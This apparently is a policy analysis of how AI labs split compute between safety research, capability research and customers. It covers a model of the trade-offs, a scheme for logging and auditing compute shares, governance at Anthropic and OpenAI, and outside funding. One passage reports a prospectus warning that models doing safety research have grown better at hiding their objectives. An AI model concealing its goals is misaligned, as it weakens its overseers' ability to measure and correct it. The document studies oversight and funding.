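Taking compute for safety research from customers is as good as taking it from capability research when customers are left with 63.5% of the lab's compute. While customers have more than that, the compute should come from them, and once they have less, some should also come from capability research. If the regulator allows deeper cuts to customer services, a larger share should come from capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have little compute left.

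### What drives Gan's results

The answer changes when capability research takes more than 64% of a lab's compute. Cutting that share by one percentage point then causes so little delay that capability research is a better source of compute than customers, however much compute customers could use. According to Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 served paying customers. That leaves at least 73%, so on those figures Anthropic should slow its capability research instead of taking compute from customers. But the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share might be below 64%.

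Gan's assumption that the value of services rises with the square root of compute matters as much. If value rises with the fourth root instead, customers miss lost compute more, and the compute for safety research should come from capability research in every case. If value rises in direct proportion to compute, the compute for safety research should come from customers, even when they could use none of the compute freed later. Capability research also becomes the better source if its pace depends only weakly on compute, or if most safety learning needs no dedicated compute.

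The fall to 51% depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a value at which a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, another judgement he adapted from the AI Futures Project. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 97.9%, and giving safety about 14.5% of compute throughout cuts it only to 96.8%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the lab finishes. If it instead continues from its final monthly level and falls only as safety knowledge grows, the same plan leaves the chance above 99%.

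Gan's most useful result for the debate about crowding out is that a regulator might not need to know this productivity before choosing a share. He compared 13 possibilities for how safety research works. In the ten where safety work did not also advance capability, a share fixed in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the best choice under full knowledge. The uncertainty affected how much danger remained far more than it affected the best split. That weakens the case for holding back safety compute until its returns are easier to forecast. But Gan tested only fixed shares and a limited range of possibilities, and mistakes were much more harmful when safety research also sped up capability.

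The model doesn't explain why labs neglect safety, because its lab follows the regulator's orders. Its assumptions conflict with the view that scaling pays for safety, since the lab's compute grows at the same rate however few customers it serves. If lost sales meant fewer chips next year, taking compute from customers would cost more than Gan estimates. The model represents rivals only by limiting delay to 12 months, but a real rival could also win over the customers whose service got worse.

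### Logging, classifying, publishing and auditing

Any rule about compute shares needs a way to check them. Dean and Larsen describe one in four steps.

A company first keeps a log of every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records who ran the job, when, on what kind of chip, and for how many chip-hours. It also records whether the job was for research and development, serving customers, internal use of models, or monitoring. Entries for research and development list the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. Entries for serving customers record whether the company will train on the results.

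The company then converts compute from different chips into a common unit and uses both AI and people to sort the jobs into capability and other work. It also estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare machines and new ones not yet in use. Without this estimate, a company could hide capability research by reporting busy chips as idle.

In the third step, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of its errors. It also describes about 30 projects that it classed as something other than capability research, picked at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute classed this way is misclassified, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) that the 30 include at least one misclassified project. If only 2% is misclassified, the chance is 45% for one report but 97% over six. Readers still have to recognise a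 misclassified project from the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements are punishable. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures, where executives face more serious penalties. They expect a chief executive who might be liable for a false figure to order internal checks.

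Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to evade a slowdown could defeat the basic scheme, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the audit could confirm the slowdown in their example, in which capability work falls from 66% of compute to 20%. But it would be far too imprecise to verify a small safety budget, since research other than capability work takes only 4% of compute in their example without a slowdown.

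The scheme would help most if competition is the main problem, because a lab could slow down with less fear that its rivals were secretly carrying on. If managers prefer quick results, publishing compute shares would not stop them from replacing slow safety projects with fast ones. Descriptions of randomly chosen projects might reveal the substitution, which no lab's disclosures do now. If scaling funds safety research, companies should also publish total chip-hours, since safety compute can rise even as its share falls.

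### When safety work also improves the product

The hardest part of the scheme is deciding what counts as capability research. Dean and Larsen include any compute that improves capability, even if it also makes models safer. Under Westover and Sheffield's rules, borderline work also tends to count as capability research.

Suppose a rule limits a lab's capability research to 20 of its 100 units of compute. The lab already uses all 20, plus 10 to look for hidden goals in models and 70 to serve customers. It now wants to use five more units to train its coding agent, so it adds a test of whether the agent admits its mistakes and calls the project honesty research.

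| | Reported capability research | Reported safety research | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's stated purpose decides | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| Any benefit to capability decides | 25 | 10 | No |

Under the first definition, the lab could exceed its limit by a quarter and report 50% more safety research. It could relabel almost any project this way, much as drug companies divided common diseases into rare ones. The second definition removes the reward for relabelling. It is also easier to audit, because a better coding score is easier to detect than a researcher's real motive.

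The second definition also penalizes researchers acting in good faith. A project that aimed at honesty and also improved the agent's coding would have to compete with ordinary capability research for the same 20 units. Early RLHF would have been in this position. The rule would therefore discourage the safety research that labs can most easily fund through sales, which would be a serious loss if scaling does fund safety research. The limit could count only part of each mixed project, but someone would have to estimate that part, and companies would dispute the estimates.

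### Who controls Anthropic

A lab could also protect safety research by giving control to people who care about it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, describes such an arrangement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the company is creating five classes of common stock but will sell only one to the public.

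The seven founders will hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to profits. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The founders' share counts in elections for the other directors. Ordinary buyers get one vote per share and can't outvote the founders.

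A commentator in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) suggests that founder control could protect long-term research from demands for quick profits, while concentrating power in a small group. It would protect only against pressure that shareholders exert through votes. Bernstein found that listed companies lost skilled inventors, and founder control doesn't stop a researcher from selling shares and leaving. It also doesn't protect long-term research if the founders themselves prefer research that gives quick results.

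The Trust could in principle choose directors who insist on a large safety budget, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that it will. He reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its newest member is Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. He may be very good at spotting financial trouble, but judging whether an interpretability team needs more chips takes different knowledge.

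Neither Anthropic's public benefit duty nor the Trust's power to elect directors sets an amount for safety research. As Gan notes, Anthropic states in its prospectus that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Managers can therefore move chips from safety to capability research without breaking any published commitment, as OpenAI's managers could. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September commits them to monitoring, independent audits and oversight by a board committee, but Gan found no commitment of compute to safety research in it.

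Anthropic's spending plans also put pressure on any budget it sets for itself. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all its compute commitments at about $800 billion. He counts $131 billion on hand, less than a third of the leases alone. Anthropic isn't short of cash today, because the payments will be spread over years and sales are large, at $16.8 billion in the third quarter. But if sales fell short, research without a quick payoff would be an obvious thing to cut.

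Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down alone. He also says that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if this plan fails. Anthropic says, though, that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up. Founder control protects the company from impatient shareholders but not from competitors. If the third view is right, different owners in the same race would probably make similar choices.

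Governance also depends on good information, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a warning that this information may get worse. Anthropic tells investors that its models increasingly do its safety research and have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. That would make it hard to copy the nuclear industry, where insurance gives each company a reason to watch the others.

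### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI also answers to a body with a public mission, its nonprofit foundation. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the for-profit company and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee at the foundation can require the company to hold back a model. These powers don't guarantee any team a budget.

The foundation also promised at the time to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. It can fund researchers outside OpenAI, but a grant to a university doesn't give OpenAI's alignment team more chips. Because much of the foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, it can afford more safety grants when the company does well. This is a very direct version of the view that scaling pays for safety. If that view is wrong, the foundation has a financial reason to be lenient with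 the company it oversees.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's public benefit status more important than OpenAI's foundation and suggested that some investors might value the company less because of it. Even a purely legal commitment to the public could therefore lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise money for compute.

### Money from outside the labs

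Governments and charities can pay for research that labs neglect, as the National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year prostate cancer trial. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers researchers up to £1 million each, along with compute. Its funders include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, several charities, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Like the Electric Power Research Institute, it pools money from rival companies, but its public funders could keep it going if the companies left.

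Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that AI safety grants total hundreds of millions of dollars a year and will soon pass $1 billion. This is small compared with the labs' own resources. Anthropic's safety compute alone was worth about $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year at July's rate, and outside grants also have to cover salaries.

The main shortage may be of grantmakers rather than money. Hazell thinks only 30 to 60 people in the world make these grants. If they had to give away $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because of this shortage. 80,000 Hours has some interest in making this case, because it is a careers charity trying to recruit grantmakers and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder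 in the field. But the British networks' unspent allowances suggest that the problem is real.

Outside funding can also be narrow. Coefficient Giving says its main donor, Good Ventures, declines to fund some grants that Coefficient considers outstanding. More donors would help, since researchers rejected by one could apply to another, whereas an interpretability researcher inside a lab usually has only one source of compute. Grantmakers may also want quick results, and a grant that ends after a year or two encourages researchers to choose low-risk projects, much as a lab's quarterly review does.

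If labs neglect safety research because its returns are slow or go to others, outside funding is a direct remedy. It works less well if Anthropic is right that the most important research needs frontier models. Canale could use open models to study how alignment effort grows with model size, but a charity can't buy the right to retrain Anthropic's latest model or examine its internals. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, companies could meet their safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. This would give the nonprofits chips but not access to the models.

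The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts, in an admittedly rough forecast, that AI will speed up most capability research tenfold before it does the same for safety research, because capability research has clearer feedback. It calls for companies to give safety researchers privileged access to their models. A lab that did so could help outside researchers without giving up much compute, but it would have to trust them with some of its most valuable secrets. The lab could also withdraw the access at any time.
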